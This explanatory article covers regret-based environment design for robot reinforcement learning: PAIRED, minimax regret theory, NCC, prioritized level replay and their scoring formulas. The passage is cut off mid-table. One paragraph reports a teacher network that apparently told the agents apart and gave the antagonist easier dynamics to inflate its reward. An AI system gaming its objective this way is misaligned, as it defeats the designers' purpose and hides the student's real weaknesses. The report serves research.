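# Regret-based unsupervised environment design for training robust, cautious robot policies

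## What is regret-based environment design, and how does it differ from random or worst-case training?

Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods for using a simulator to train robots and other systems that act. One process learns how to act, and a second, the teacher, chooses the scenarios it practises on. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues named the problem in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). They describe a warehouse robot that has to pick objects out of a bin. The objects can be arranged in countless ways, some stacked on others, and a developer who tries to list every arrangement will spend a lot of time and probably still miss some. In their approach, the developer supplies only a simulator with adjustable settings, and the teacher chooses which settings to train on.

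Regret-based environment design chooses training scenarios where the learner falls furthest short of what was achievable. Of two older approaches, one chooses scenarios at random and the other chooses those where the learner scores lowest. For a robot that may meet spills, drops or people, the method determines which hazards it practises on before it meets real ones.

### Learning to act in a simulator

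In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, which the designer has tied to the task. A delivery robot might earn points for handing over a parcel and lose points for every second spent and every collision. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is an episode, and the return is the total discounted reward that the policy collects in it:

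r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. Dennis and colleagues set it to 0.995 in their maze experiments, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 61 percent of its full value. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average return over the simulator's random events.

Robots rarely see everything that matters, so researchers model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which separates the true state of the world from the observation the policy receives. In the mazes used by Dennis and colleagues, for example, the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 grid of tiles. Such a policy needs memory, so *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) defines the policy as a function of the whole history of observations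 and actions. But even a policy with memory has to behave the same way in two corridors that have looked exactly alike so far.

### A simulator with open settings

An underspecified environment is a POMDP with an added set Θ of free parameters, which leave open some of the layout, physics and reward that an ordinary POMDP fixes. Choosing a value θ from Θ produces a level, which is one fully specified training scenario. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the simulator, before its parameters are set, to a video game's level editor.

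What the parameters control depends on the simulator. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives friction coefficients and maze layouts as examples. In a maze, the level typically sets the positions of the goal and the obstacles, while the rules of movement and the reward stay the same. Parameters may also change during an episode, as when the teacher pushes on a simulated robot with a different force at every time step. The teacher can only choose settings in Θ, so if none of them produces a wet floor, it cannot train the robot on one.

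The student (the policy being trained) starts out random. The teacher proposes levels, the student practises on them, and the teacher proposes more based on how the student did. After this loop of training, researchers test the student on levels they held back. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes the loop as a coupling, in which the current mix of levels determines the experience that shapes the student, and the student's behaviour determines the information available for choosing the next mix. The student's target therefore changes as it learns, which makes this training harder to keep stable than training on a fixed set of levels.

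### Three ways to choose levels

Every method trains the student to raise its return on the levels it encounters. The methods differ in the quantity that the teacher maximises. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) writes this quantity as a utility function of the policy and the level.

If the utility is a constant, every level is as good as every other and the teacher picks at random. This is domain randomization, training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. If the utility is the student's return with a minus sign in front, the teacher seeks out the levels with the lowest return, which is worst-case training. A regret-based teacher maximises

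regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return, π is the student's policy and π\* is the best policy for that one level. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when nothing could have done better than the student did. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still uses this definition, as does most of the field. Its weak point is the term U(π\*, θ), since nobody knows the best achievable return on a complicated level without first solving it. Practical methods use a computable stand-in, a regret score. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues proposed, takes its stand-in from the performance of a second agent.

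In a maze task, random placement scatters blocks across the grid and rarely lines them up into walls, so the student gets little practice with anything like a real maze. A worst-case teacher is rewarded for walling off the goal completely. The regret-based teacher built mazes with longer and more winding routes that still led to the goal.

### A delivery robot in three corridors

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a fixed policy and the simulator contains three levels: a clear corridor, a corridor with a spill the robot could go around, and a sealed corridor. In the sealed corridor, the highest score any policy can get is −5, the penalty for the time that passes before the episode ends.

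| Level | Best achievable return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Corridor with a spill | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Sealed corridor | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Domain randomization gives each level a third of the training time, regardless of what the robot can already do. Worst-case training picks the sealed corridor because the robot scores lowest there, at −5. Practice there is wasted, since no policy could do better. The regret-based teacher picks the spill, where the robot scores 6 points less than a better policy would.

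Suppose the robot now learns to steer around the spill and its return there rises from 2 to 7.5. Regret on that level drops to 0.5, leaving the clear corridor with the highest regret, at 1. The teacher therefore switches to the corridor, where the robot is still slightly inefficient, while a worst-case teacher would keep sending it to the sealed door. When researchers say that regret produces a curriculum, they mean this shift in which levels the teacher chooses.

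The two teachers also respond differently to changes unrelated to skill. Suppose the parcels in the spill corridor become less valuable, so that every policy's return there falls by 8. The robot, back at its original skill, now gets −6 and the best policy gets 0. Worst-case training switches from the sealed corridor to the spill because −6 is lower than −5. The regret in the spill corridor is still 6, so the regret-based teacher's choice doesn't change.

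Worst-case training can still be useful if the designer can restrict the simulator to levels that some policy can solve. In that case, the lowest return may well indicate a real weakness. But the designer must then know in advance which levels are solvable, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for using a teacher.

### The decision rules behind the teachers

So far, the teacher has chosen levels for a fixed policy, but training must also choose a policy without knowing which level the robot will face. Decision theorists call this kind of problem decision under ignorance. The decision-maker can list the possible states of the world but has no credible probabilities for them. Here the states are levels, the options are policies and the payoffs are returns. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared the main rules for such choices by the axioms each satisfies, and Dennis and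 colleagues used his terminology to classify the three kinds of training.

| How the teacher picks levels | Decision rule | Policy that the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Laplace's principle of insufficient reason | Highest average return, with all levels weighted equally |
| Lowest return | Wald's maximin | Highest minimum return |
| Highest regret | Savage's minimax regret | Smallest maximum regret |

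The link between the columns is easiest to see for the two adversarial teachers. Suppose student and teacher train until neither could gain by changing its behaviour alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. A student facing a worst-case teacher then has a policy whose lowest return is as high as possible, while a student facing a regret-based teacher has one whose largest regret is as small as possible. Real training may never reach such an equilibrium. More generally, Dennis and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, almost any sensible ranking of policies matches some way of choosing levels in response to a policy, so picking a teacher amounts to picking a decision rule.

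Laplace's rule is simple, but it has a well-known flaw: its choice can depend on how the states are divided. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates this with two options. One pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other pays 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the second state is split into two states with identical payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and the other option wins, although nothing about the world has changed. Choosing training levels at random has the same problem. If a simulator counts the clear corridor once and the spill at fifty different positions, uniform sampling will show spills fifty times as often as the clear corridor.

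Wald's maximin rule avoids this, since a duplicate level cannot change a minimum, but it decides by the state with the lowest payoffs, such as the sealed corridor, even when the choice matters little there. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a case where one act pays 0 in a bad state and 20 in a good one, while another pays 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second act, which gives up 10 points in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. Minimax regret selects the first, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 10 for the second. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, find the same problem with maximin in energy infrastructure planning, where one disaster scenario in which every plan does badly can determine the whole decision.

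Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic", as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts, and proposed minimax regret in 1951 in a review of Abraham Wald's book. People still confuse the two rules, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), although the rules agree only in special cases. Regret is defined as the best achievable return minus the actual return, so the two rules choose the same policy if the best achievable return is the same on every level. In the corridors the best returns are 10, 8 and −5, so the rules can choose different policies.

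The regret rule also has an odd property. Because it measures every policy against the best one available, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose policy P returns 10 and 0 on two levels and policy Q returns 4 and 5. Their largest regrets are 5 and 6, so the rule chooses P. Now add a policy R that returns 0 and 12. The largest regrets become 12 for P, 7 for Q and 10 for R, so the rule chooses Q. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms could exploit this when a planner compares their bids. Robot training involves no bids, but the example shows that "best achievable" means best among some set of policies, and that the choice can depend on the set. *Econometrics For Decision Making* argues that violating the axiom against such changes is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule.

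The choice of rule made only a small difference when Anderson and Zachary tested it on randomly generated problems. They drew random costs for three decisions under two equally likely scenarios. Choosing by worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and choosing by worst regret gave 0.329, about 4 percent lower. Because the test scored average cost, Laplace's rule would have done at least as well as either. The case for regret rests much more on problems like the sealed corridor, where no policy can succeed on some levels.

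### What the regret rule promises

Two claims have made regret attractive for training robots. The first is that a regret-based teacher should produce scenarios that are hard but solvable. Regret is close to zero on levels the student has mastered, and it should also be close to zero on unsolvable levels, where every policy should do about equally badly. High regret should therefore mark the levels in between, which some policy can solve but the student cannot yet. This reasoning assumes that the teacher has something close to true regret, and that policies do about equally badly on unsolvable levels. The second assumption can fail. For example, a robot that rams the sealed door and scores −9, when it could have waited and scored −5, has a regret of 4 on a level that no policy can solve.

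The other claim is that the finished policy should not fail where success was possible. Dennis and colleagues use two small examples to show that neither rival rule can ensure this. They count returns from 75 to 100 as success and returns from −1 to 0 as failure. In their first example, one policy returns 0 on both of two levels, and another returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects the policy that always fails because its worst return is 0 rather than −1, even though success is impossible on the level where the other policy returns −1. Minimax regret selects the policy that succeeds on one level because its largest regret is 1, while the other's is 100.

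Their second example has five levels. One policy succeeds on all of them, with a return of 75 on each. Each of five other policies fails on a different level, returning 0 there and 100 on the other four. When the levels are weighted equally, each of these five policies averages 80 and the reliable policy averages 75, so training on random levels favours a policy that fails a fifth of the time. Changing the weights doesn't help, because under any fixed weighting at least one of the five averages 80 or more. Training for minimax regret favours the reliable policy, because its largest regret is 25 and each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

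The guarantee has two conditions. First, every success must earn a higher return than every failure, by a margin wider than the spread of returns within either group. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a delivery robot whose returns change gradually, with no clear line between completed and failed deliveries. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Such a policy may not exist if there is a hazard that the robot cannot see in time.

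## How does PAIRED use a second agent to estimate regret?

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the student. The best achievable return on a level is unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's return in its place and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the student's.

### One round of training

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once: the teacher, the student and the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues call the teacher the adversary and the student the protagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

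1. The teacher chooses the parameters θ, which define a level.
2. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
3. The program subtracts the student's return from the antagonist's to estimate the student's regret.
4. All three networks update by reinforcement learning. The teacher and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the student receives it with a minus sign.

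In symbols, with π^P for the student's policy and π^A for the antagonist's, the quantity in step 3 is

Regret^θ(π^P, π^A) = U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P).

If the antagonist had the best possible policy for the level, the gap between its score and the student's would be the true regret. The teacher is rewarded only when the antagonist outscores the student, so it gets nothing for a sealed maze where both score zero.

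The antagonist is still learning, so the difference usually understates the true regret. In the spill corridor from the earlier example, the best achievable return was 8 and the robot got 2. An antagonist that gets 5 there gives an estimate of 3, when the true regret is 6. If the antagonist also gets only 2, the estimate is zero and the teacher has no reason to return to the level, even though the robot still has a lot to learn on it.

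In practice, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best episode with the student's average:

Regret ≈ max U(τ^A) − mean U(τ^P),

where τ^A and τ^P are the episodes that each agent played on the level. They found that this reduced noise and gave the teacher a more accurate reward for building levels that were hard but solvable. Suppose both agents reach the goal in half their episodes, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. The difference between their averages is 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is the right answer if a better policy could succeed every time. It is wrong if success depends on a door that opens at random half the time, since no policy could then average more than 0.5 and the true regret is 0. Taking the maximum treats a lucky episode as skill.

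The student cannot affect the antagonist's return on a given level, so it minimises regret on that level by maximising its own return. Dennis and colleagues therefore tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward, with only the teacher maximising regret. The agents learned to solve longer mazes this way. The researchers suspect that regret is a noisy training signal because it changes whenever the other agent has a good or bad episode. For their main tests on new mazes, they nevertheless used policies trained on regret.

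### Why a reward for speed favours easy levels

In the maze task, an agent that reaches the goal at step M receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where T is the maximum number of steps in an episode. An agent that never reaches the goal receives 0.

Suppose T is 250 and the student fails on two mazes. The antagonist solves one in 10 steps, for a reward of 0.964, and the other in 100 steps, for 0.64. The teacher gets more reward from the shorter maze, so it builds similar mazes. Once the student learns to solve the short maze, the regret there falls to about zero, and the teacher gets more reward from the 100-step maze. The teacher therefore has an incentive to build the easiest level that the student still fails, and the difficulty rises as the student improves. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from developmental psychology for tasks just beyond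 what a learner can already do.

The argument depends on the student learning from the easy levels. If it doesn't, the teacher has no incentive to move on.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 is the earlier guarantee that a minimax regret policy does not fail where success was possible. It concerns the decision rule, not the training. If successes earn returns from Sₘᵢₙ to Sₘₐₓ and failures earn returns from Fₘᵢₙ to Fₘₐₓ, the gap is C = Sₘᵢₙ − Fₘₐₓ and the first condition reads

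Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ < C and Fₘₐₓ − Fₘᵢₙ < C.

The proof starts from the policy in the second condition, which succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret is at most Sₘₐₓ − Sₘᵢₙ on a solvable level and at most Fₘₐₓ − Fₘᵢₙ on an unsolvable one, so its maximum regret is below C. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least C there. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore cannot fail on a solvable level.

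The maze reward does not meet these conditions. An agent that reaches the goal almost immediately gets nearly 1 and one that reaches it at the last step gets 0.1, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9. The slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. When failure is worth 0, the theorem requires the slowest success to be worth more than half as much as the fastest, but the maze's time penalty can cut the reward by up to 90 percent. A strong reward for speed helps order the curriculum, but the theorem then no longer applies to the task.

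Theorem 2 connects the decision rule to the three networks. It assumes a Nash equilibrium among all three. It also assumes that the antagonist and the teacher are jointly a best response to the student, meaning that they could not gain even by changing together. Under these assumptions the student has a minimax regret policy:

π^P ∈ argmin over π of [ max over π^A and θ of Regret^θ(π, π^A) ].

The proof treats the antagonist and the teacher as a single player because they receive the same reward. The student receives the negative of that reward, so the game is two-player and zero-sum. By the minimax theorem, the student's equilibrium policy in such a game minimises the maximum reward the other player can get, which here is the regret.

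The joint condition rules out some Nash equilibria in which the student is useless. Suppose the teacher builds only sealed mazes and both agents stand still. The teacher gains nothing by opening a maze, because neither agent would walk to the goal, and neither agent gains by learning to walk while every maze is sealed. No network can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The joint condition excludes it, because the teacher could open a maze while the antagonist learned to solve it, and both would gain.

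Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, or U^θ(π^P) ≥ U^θ(π^A) for every θ. Regret at equilibrium cannot be above zero, because the student could always copy the antagonist. If regret were above zero on a level the teacher wasn't choosing, the teacher would switch to that level. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is, since even two agents that stand still satisfy it.

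Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and neither bounds the student's regret if it doesn't. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

### The maze and hopper experiments

In the maze experiments, the teacher built each level in 52 actions, placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. For each action, it chose one of the 169 cells inside the border wall. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a worst-case teacher with the same design but no antagonist. They tested the finished policies on hand-designed mazes, with 10 trials for each of five training runs that used different random seeds.

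| Test level | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% solved | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% solved | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on easier tests, such as an open grid with scattered blocks, although worst-case training did significantly worse on one of these tests. PAIRED clearly outperformed the other methods of 2020 on levels with long, winding routes, but it still failed most of these trials. Five training runs is also a small sample. Two policies that always solved the labyrinth and three that never did would give the same 40 percent. The researchers had picked training settings using validation levels that included a different labyrinth and a different maze, so their choices already favoured policies that cope with such layouts.

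The other experiment used the hopper, a one-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The teacher applied extra torque to each joint at every time step. Over the first 300 training iterations, the limit on this torque rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. The worst-case teacher could then make the task impossible, and the student's return fell to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher also lowered the return but kept the task solvable. When Dennis and colleagues changed the robot's mass and the friction, the PAIRED policy collected more reward than the worst-case policy. They did not compare PAIRED with domain randomization in this experiment. A designer could also have kept the worst-case teacher useful by setting a lower torque limit.

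The hopper's teacher observed only the time step, and both agents received the same torques. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a robotics trial without that protection. Dennis and colleagues let the teacher change a joint's resistance during the episode, and training failed. The teacher appeared to distinguish the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the student and making the task easier for the antagonist. This raised the reward of both the teacher and the antagonist without exposing any weakness in the student.

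The researchers never fully established how the teacher told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents may have come to visit different states, so the teacher could tell from the robot's current state which agent was controlling it. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the teacher could identify. The subtraction in step 3 only makes sense if both agents face the same level. A maze that is complete before either agent enters it meets that requirement, but a level with a simulated pedestrian who reacts to the robot might not.

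### Why PAIRED is hard to train

PAIRED can stall if the antagonist stops improving, because the teacher gets no reward for levels beyond the antagonist's ability. Dennis and colleagues anticipated this and tried replacing the fixed antagonist with either the best performer in a population of agents or whichever of two agents was currently doing better. Both alternatives did worse than the original on new mazes, though still better than random or worst-case training. They think the teacher and the antagonist could no longer coordinate in the way Theorem 2 requires because the antagonist kept changing.

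The teacher also has a difficult learning problem. It builds a maze over 52 actions and then receives a single reward that doesn't show which blocks helped. Both agents keep changing, so the same maze can earn a different reward later.

The way the teacher places objects can determine whether it learns. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that went through all 169 cells in order, choosing whether to put the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each one. The mazes that agents solved in this version had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the version they kept. They suspect that an untrained teacher of this kind mostly builds impossible mazes. Neither agent can learn anything from those mazes, so the teacher gets no regret signal to learn from.

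PAIRED failed in a different way on a car racing task, in which the teacher draws a track through 12 control points. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), PAIRED students deteriorated until they could no longer drive the game's original, simpler tracks. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* describes the same failure in more detail. The teacher's tracks became simpler during training, until they were little more than round loops. After 5 million training steps, the antagonist could drive these tracks but the student still could not, even though both had trained on them with the same algorithm.

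The teacher kept building the round track, as its reward encouraged. The track was an easy level, but the student never learned to drive it, so the regret stayed high. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that regret reflects what a student could in theory gain from a level, which may be far from what the student actually learns there. The paper also objects to the overhead of running several agents.

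In the 2021 car racing tests, selecting the more useful levels from randomly generated ones worked better than PAIRED. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* concludes that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train the teacher. Many later methods replay or edit stored levels instead.

### Repairs to the original method

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* tests three changes to PAIRED that keep the comparison between two agents. One is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions, which is given to the teacher and both agents. Without it, the teacher had settled on a narrow set of designs and often built nearly empty mazes.

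Behavioural cloning trains the student to copy the antagonist by adding a penalty, D_KL(π^A ‖ π^P), which grows as the student's action probabilities diverge from the antagonist's. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student. The penalty is useful when the antagonist can already drive a track that the student cannot. But the estimated regret shrinks as the student's behaviour gets closer to the antagonist's, however well or badly the two agents perform.

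The table gives average results on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits (10 training runs) and on 12 test mazes (five runs). The last row gives results for a rival method that replays stored levels and, in the final column, also edits them.

| Training method | Car racing: mean return | Trained with 25 blocks: mazes solved | Trained with up to 60 blocks: mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
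| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way cloning | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way cloning | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay of stored levels | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus alone produced a large improvement in every column, which suggests that much of PAIRED's poor performance came from a teacher that explored too little. The effects of cloning were less consistent. Two-way cloning with an entropy bonus was the best method in car racing, but two-way cloning alone made PAIRED worse on both sets of mazes. A developer would have to test which version suits a new robot task. The averages may also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose their settings using three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes.

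Their third change kept PAIRED's second agent but replaced the learned teacher, a network that builds levels from scratch, with an evolutionary one. The new teacher makes random edits to stored levels and keeps those with high estimated regret between the two agents. With this change alone, agents solved 50 percent of the test mazes after training with up to 60 blocks. In a separate comparison of 10 runs, agents trained with both this change and one-way cloning solved 79 percent, against 75 percent for the rival method that edits stored levels.

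### A method that provably converges

These repairs made training steadier but came with no proof that it converges. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) set out to supply one in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They point out that the original analysis assumes the student chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies. In practice, PAIRED adjusts neural network weights by gradient steps. The objective is then irregular in both the student's and the teacher's weights, and optimisation theory gives no general guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

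Their method, NCC (for nonconvex-concave), makes the teacher's side of the problem simple. It has no antagonist and no network that builds levels. The teacher works from a fixed list of N levels and only sets the probability yᵢ of training on each one. If x stands for the student's parameters and sᵢ(x) for its regret on level i, the objective is

min over x, max over y, of f(x, y) = Σ yᵢ sᵢ(x) + α H(y), where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ.

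The first term is the expected regret. H(y) is the entropy of the teacher's choice, which increases as the probabilities become more even, and α sets its weight. For any given student, this objective has a single peak, where yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). In the earlier example, the regrets were 1 for the clear corridor, 6 for the spill and 0 for the sealed corridor. With α = 2, the teacher's best choice gives them about 7, 88 and 4 percent of the training, respectively. As α approaches zero, the spill's share approaches 100 percent.

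The student and the teacher update at the same time, but the teacher takes much larger steps, so its probabilities stay close to the peak as the student changes. The convergence proof makes these assumptions:

- The number of levels and the length of episodes are finite, and the states and rewards are bounded.
- The student's policy changes smoothly with its parameters, and every action keeps at least a small probability.
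- Every level keeps at least a small probability of selection.
- The score is the true regret or the negative of the return, so that what the student gains the teacher loses.

Under these assumptions, for any tolerance ε above zero, the method finds parameters x\* such that

‖∇ₓ max over y of f(x\*, y)‖ < ε.

The student's objective is then nearly flat at x\*, so small changes to the policy would bring almost no improvement. The bound on the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when ε is small, so halving the tolerance can take 16 times as many updates.

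This guarantee about training, which PAIRED lacks, is weaker than a guarantee of finding a minimax regret policy. A much better policy may exist that small adjustments cannot reach. The guarantee also applies to one of the policies found during training, not necessarily the last, and covers only the levels on the list. Using regret as the score requires knowing the best achievable return on each of those levels, which PAIRED uses the antagonist to estimate.

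In their main experiments, Monette and colleagues dropped several of the assumptions because keeping them worsened performance. The practical version can use a more elaborate learning algorithm, swap low-scoring levels for new ones and use scores that the proof does not cover. They tested it in three environments with 10 training runs each. They compared it with domain randomization and with methods that select from randomly drawn levels, but not with PAIRED.

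Of the three environments, only mazes allowed true regret to be calculated. There, NCC solved more test levels than the earlier methods. With regret as its score, it also did far better than any other method on the solvable levels where policies performed worst. This is the best evidence that minimising true regret makes a policy more robust, though it comes from a grid world.

NCC's largest improvement was in XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid-world tasks, but only when it scored levels by learnability. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level, so it is highest when the student succeeds half the time. The convergence proof does not cover this score. In Craftax, a complex survival game, NCC beat the best earlier method using a generalised form of learnability. A simpler method that selected levels by the same score did about as well, so the improvement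 in Craftax probably came more from the score than from how NCC trains its teacher.

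## How do prioritized level replay and ACCEL find useful levels?

Prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels at random, scores each by how much the student could still learn from it, and returns most often to those with high scores. It needs neither a learned teacher nor a second agent. ACCEL extends PLR by making small edits to high-scoring levels to produce new ones. PLR dates from 2020 and ACCEL from 2022, and researchers still compare new methods with both.

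### Replaying the best of the random levels

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, developed the method for simulators that build each level from a random seed. The program doesn't need to know how the simulator turns a seed into a level, only that the same seed gives the same level again. Each episode has four steps:

1. The program chooses at random between drawing a new level and replaying one from its buffer, a store of earlier levels.
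2. The student plays an episode on that level.
3. The program computes a score from the episode and notes when it took place.
4. If the level is new and the buffer is full, the new level replaces the stored level with the lowest replay probability, provided the new level has the higher score.

The probability of replaying stored level i combines its score with the time since the student last played it:

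P_replay(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The level with the highest score has rank 1. The temperature β sets how strongly the program favours the top ranks. The staleness coefficient ρ sets the weight given to levels the student hasn't played for a while. c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played level i.

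Here is an invented buffer of three levels, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

| Level | Score | Episodes since last play | P_S | P_C | P_replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a spill | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Narrow doorway | 0.3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Clear corridor | 0.1 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The clear corridor has the lowest score, but the student is more likely to replay it than the doorway because the corridor's score is seven episodes old. A score reflects how the student performed on its last visit to a level. The student may since have mastered the level or forgotten how to solve it, and only another visit will update the score.

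Because the formula uses ranks, doubling the spill's score would change nothing, so one extreme score cannot dominate training. Lowering β to 0.3, the value later maze experiments used, would raise the spill's P_S from 0.55 to 0.89. These settings still vary between projects. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses β = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a buffer of 50,000 levels, compared with 4,000 in the 2021 maze experiments.

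### Scoring a level from one episode

Most of the scores rely on a value network, which the student trains alongside its policy. The network's output V(s) is a prediction of the return from state s onward. The error in this prediction over a single step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

It is positive when the step turned out better than the network predicted. A weighted sum of this error and the later ones gives the advantage estimate,

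Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count.

The original PLR score is the average absolute value of Aₜ over the episode. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that prediction errors should be small on levels the student has mastered or reliably fails, and largest on levels it is just starting to solve. They tested PLR on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, training on 200 levels of each game and testing on new ones. PLR did significantly better than uniform sampling on 10 of the games. When they combined it with the best earlier method, which alters the images the student sees, the test return was more than 76 percent above that of standard reinforcement learning.

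However, a large prediction error isn't the same as regret. At the randomly opening door from the PAIRED example, the network will keep making errors even when the policy has nothing left to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* therefore introduced two regret scores. Positive value loss keeps only the pleasant surprises:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the network's predictions with R_max, the highest return the student has ever achieved on that level:

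MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

T is the number of steps in the episode. In tasks that give rewards throughout the episode, the researchers used only the first prediction, so the score is R_max − V(s₀).

Suppose a robot takes four steps to deliver a parcel past a spill and gets a reward of 1 at the end. The network's prediction starts at 0.4, rises to 0.7 and drops to 0.3 when the spill comes into view. It recovers to 0.5 as the robot steers around the spill. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the scores are:

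| Step | V(sₜ) | δₜ | Aₜ | max(Aₜ, 0) | R_max − V(sₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.175 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.291** | **0.525** |

The Aₜ column is easiest to compute from the bottom up. The last entry equals its δ, and the one above it is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

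Suppose that on the next attempt the network makes the same predictions, but the robot slips at the last step and gets no reward. Positive value loss falls to 0.022, while MaxMC stays at 0.525 because R_max is still 1. MaxMC therefore depends less on the latest episode. But a lucky success inflates it, as it does PAIRED's estimate, and MaxMC stays inflated for the rest of training. MaxMC also gives little information about a level the robot has never solved. If every attempt so far had failed, R_max would be 0 and the score would be −0.475, even if a better policy could solve the level.

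If the best achievable return is 1 and the first prediction of 0.4 is accurate, the true regret is 0.6. Neither average equals 0.6, but replay by rank only requires the scores to put the levels in the right order. Later researchers tested directly whether they do.

Yuan and colleagues keep the replay rule but replace the score. They make a trial update on each new level, use the squared size of the change in the policy's parameters as the score, and discard the update. In their grid-world tests, the middle half of the results averaged 0.964, against 0.808 for the strongest earlier method.

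### Why the robust version trains on less data

The original PLR trains the student on new random levels as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* analyses this as a game with two teachers. One chooses the levels with the highest regret and supplies a share p of the training. The other chooses at random and supplies the rest. At a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is above the smallest possible value by at most

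2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p),

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest returns that any policy can get. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. With p = 0.95 it is 0.1, and with p = 1 it is zero.

An example from the proof, with numbers filled in, shows how random levels can pull the student away from minimax regret. There are two special levels, A and B, and a very large number of ordinary ones. The student can mix four policies, which earn these returns:

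| Policy | Level A | Level B | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

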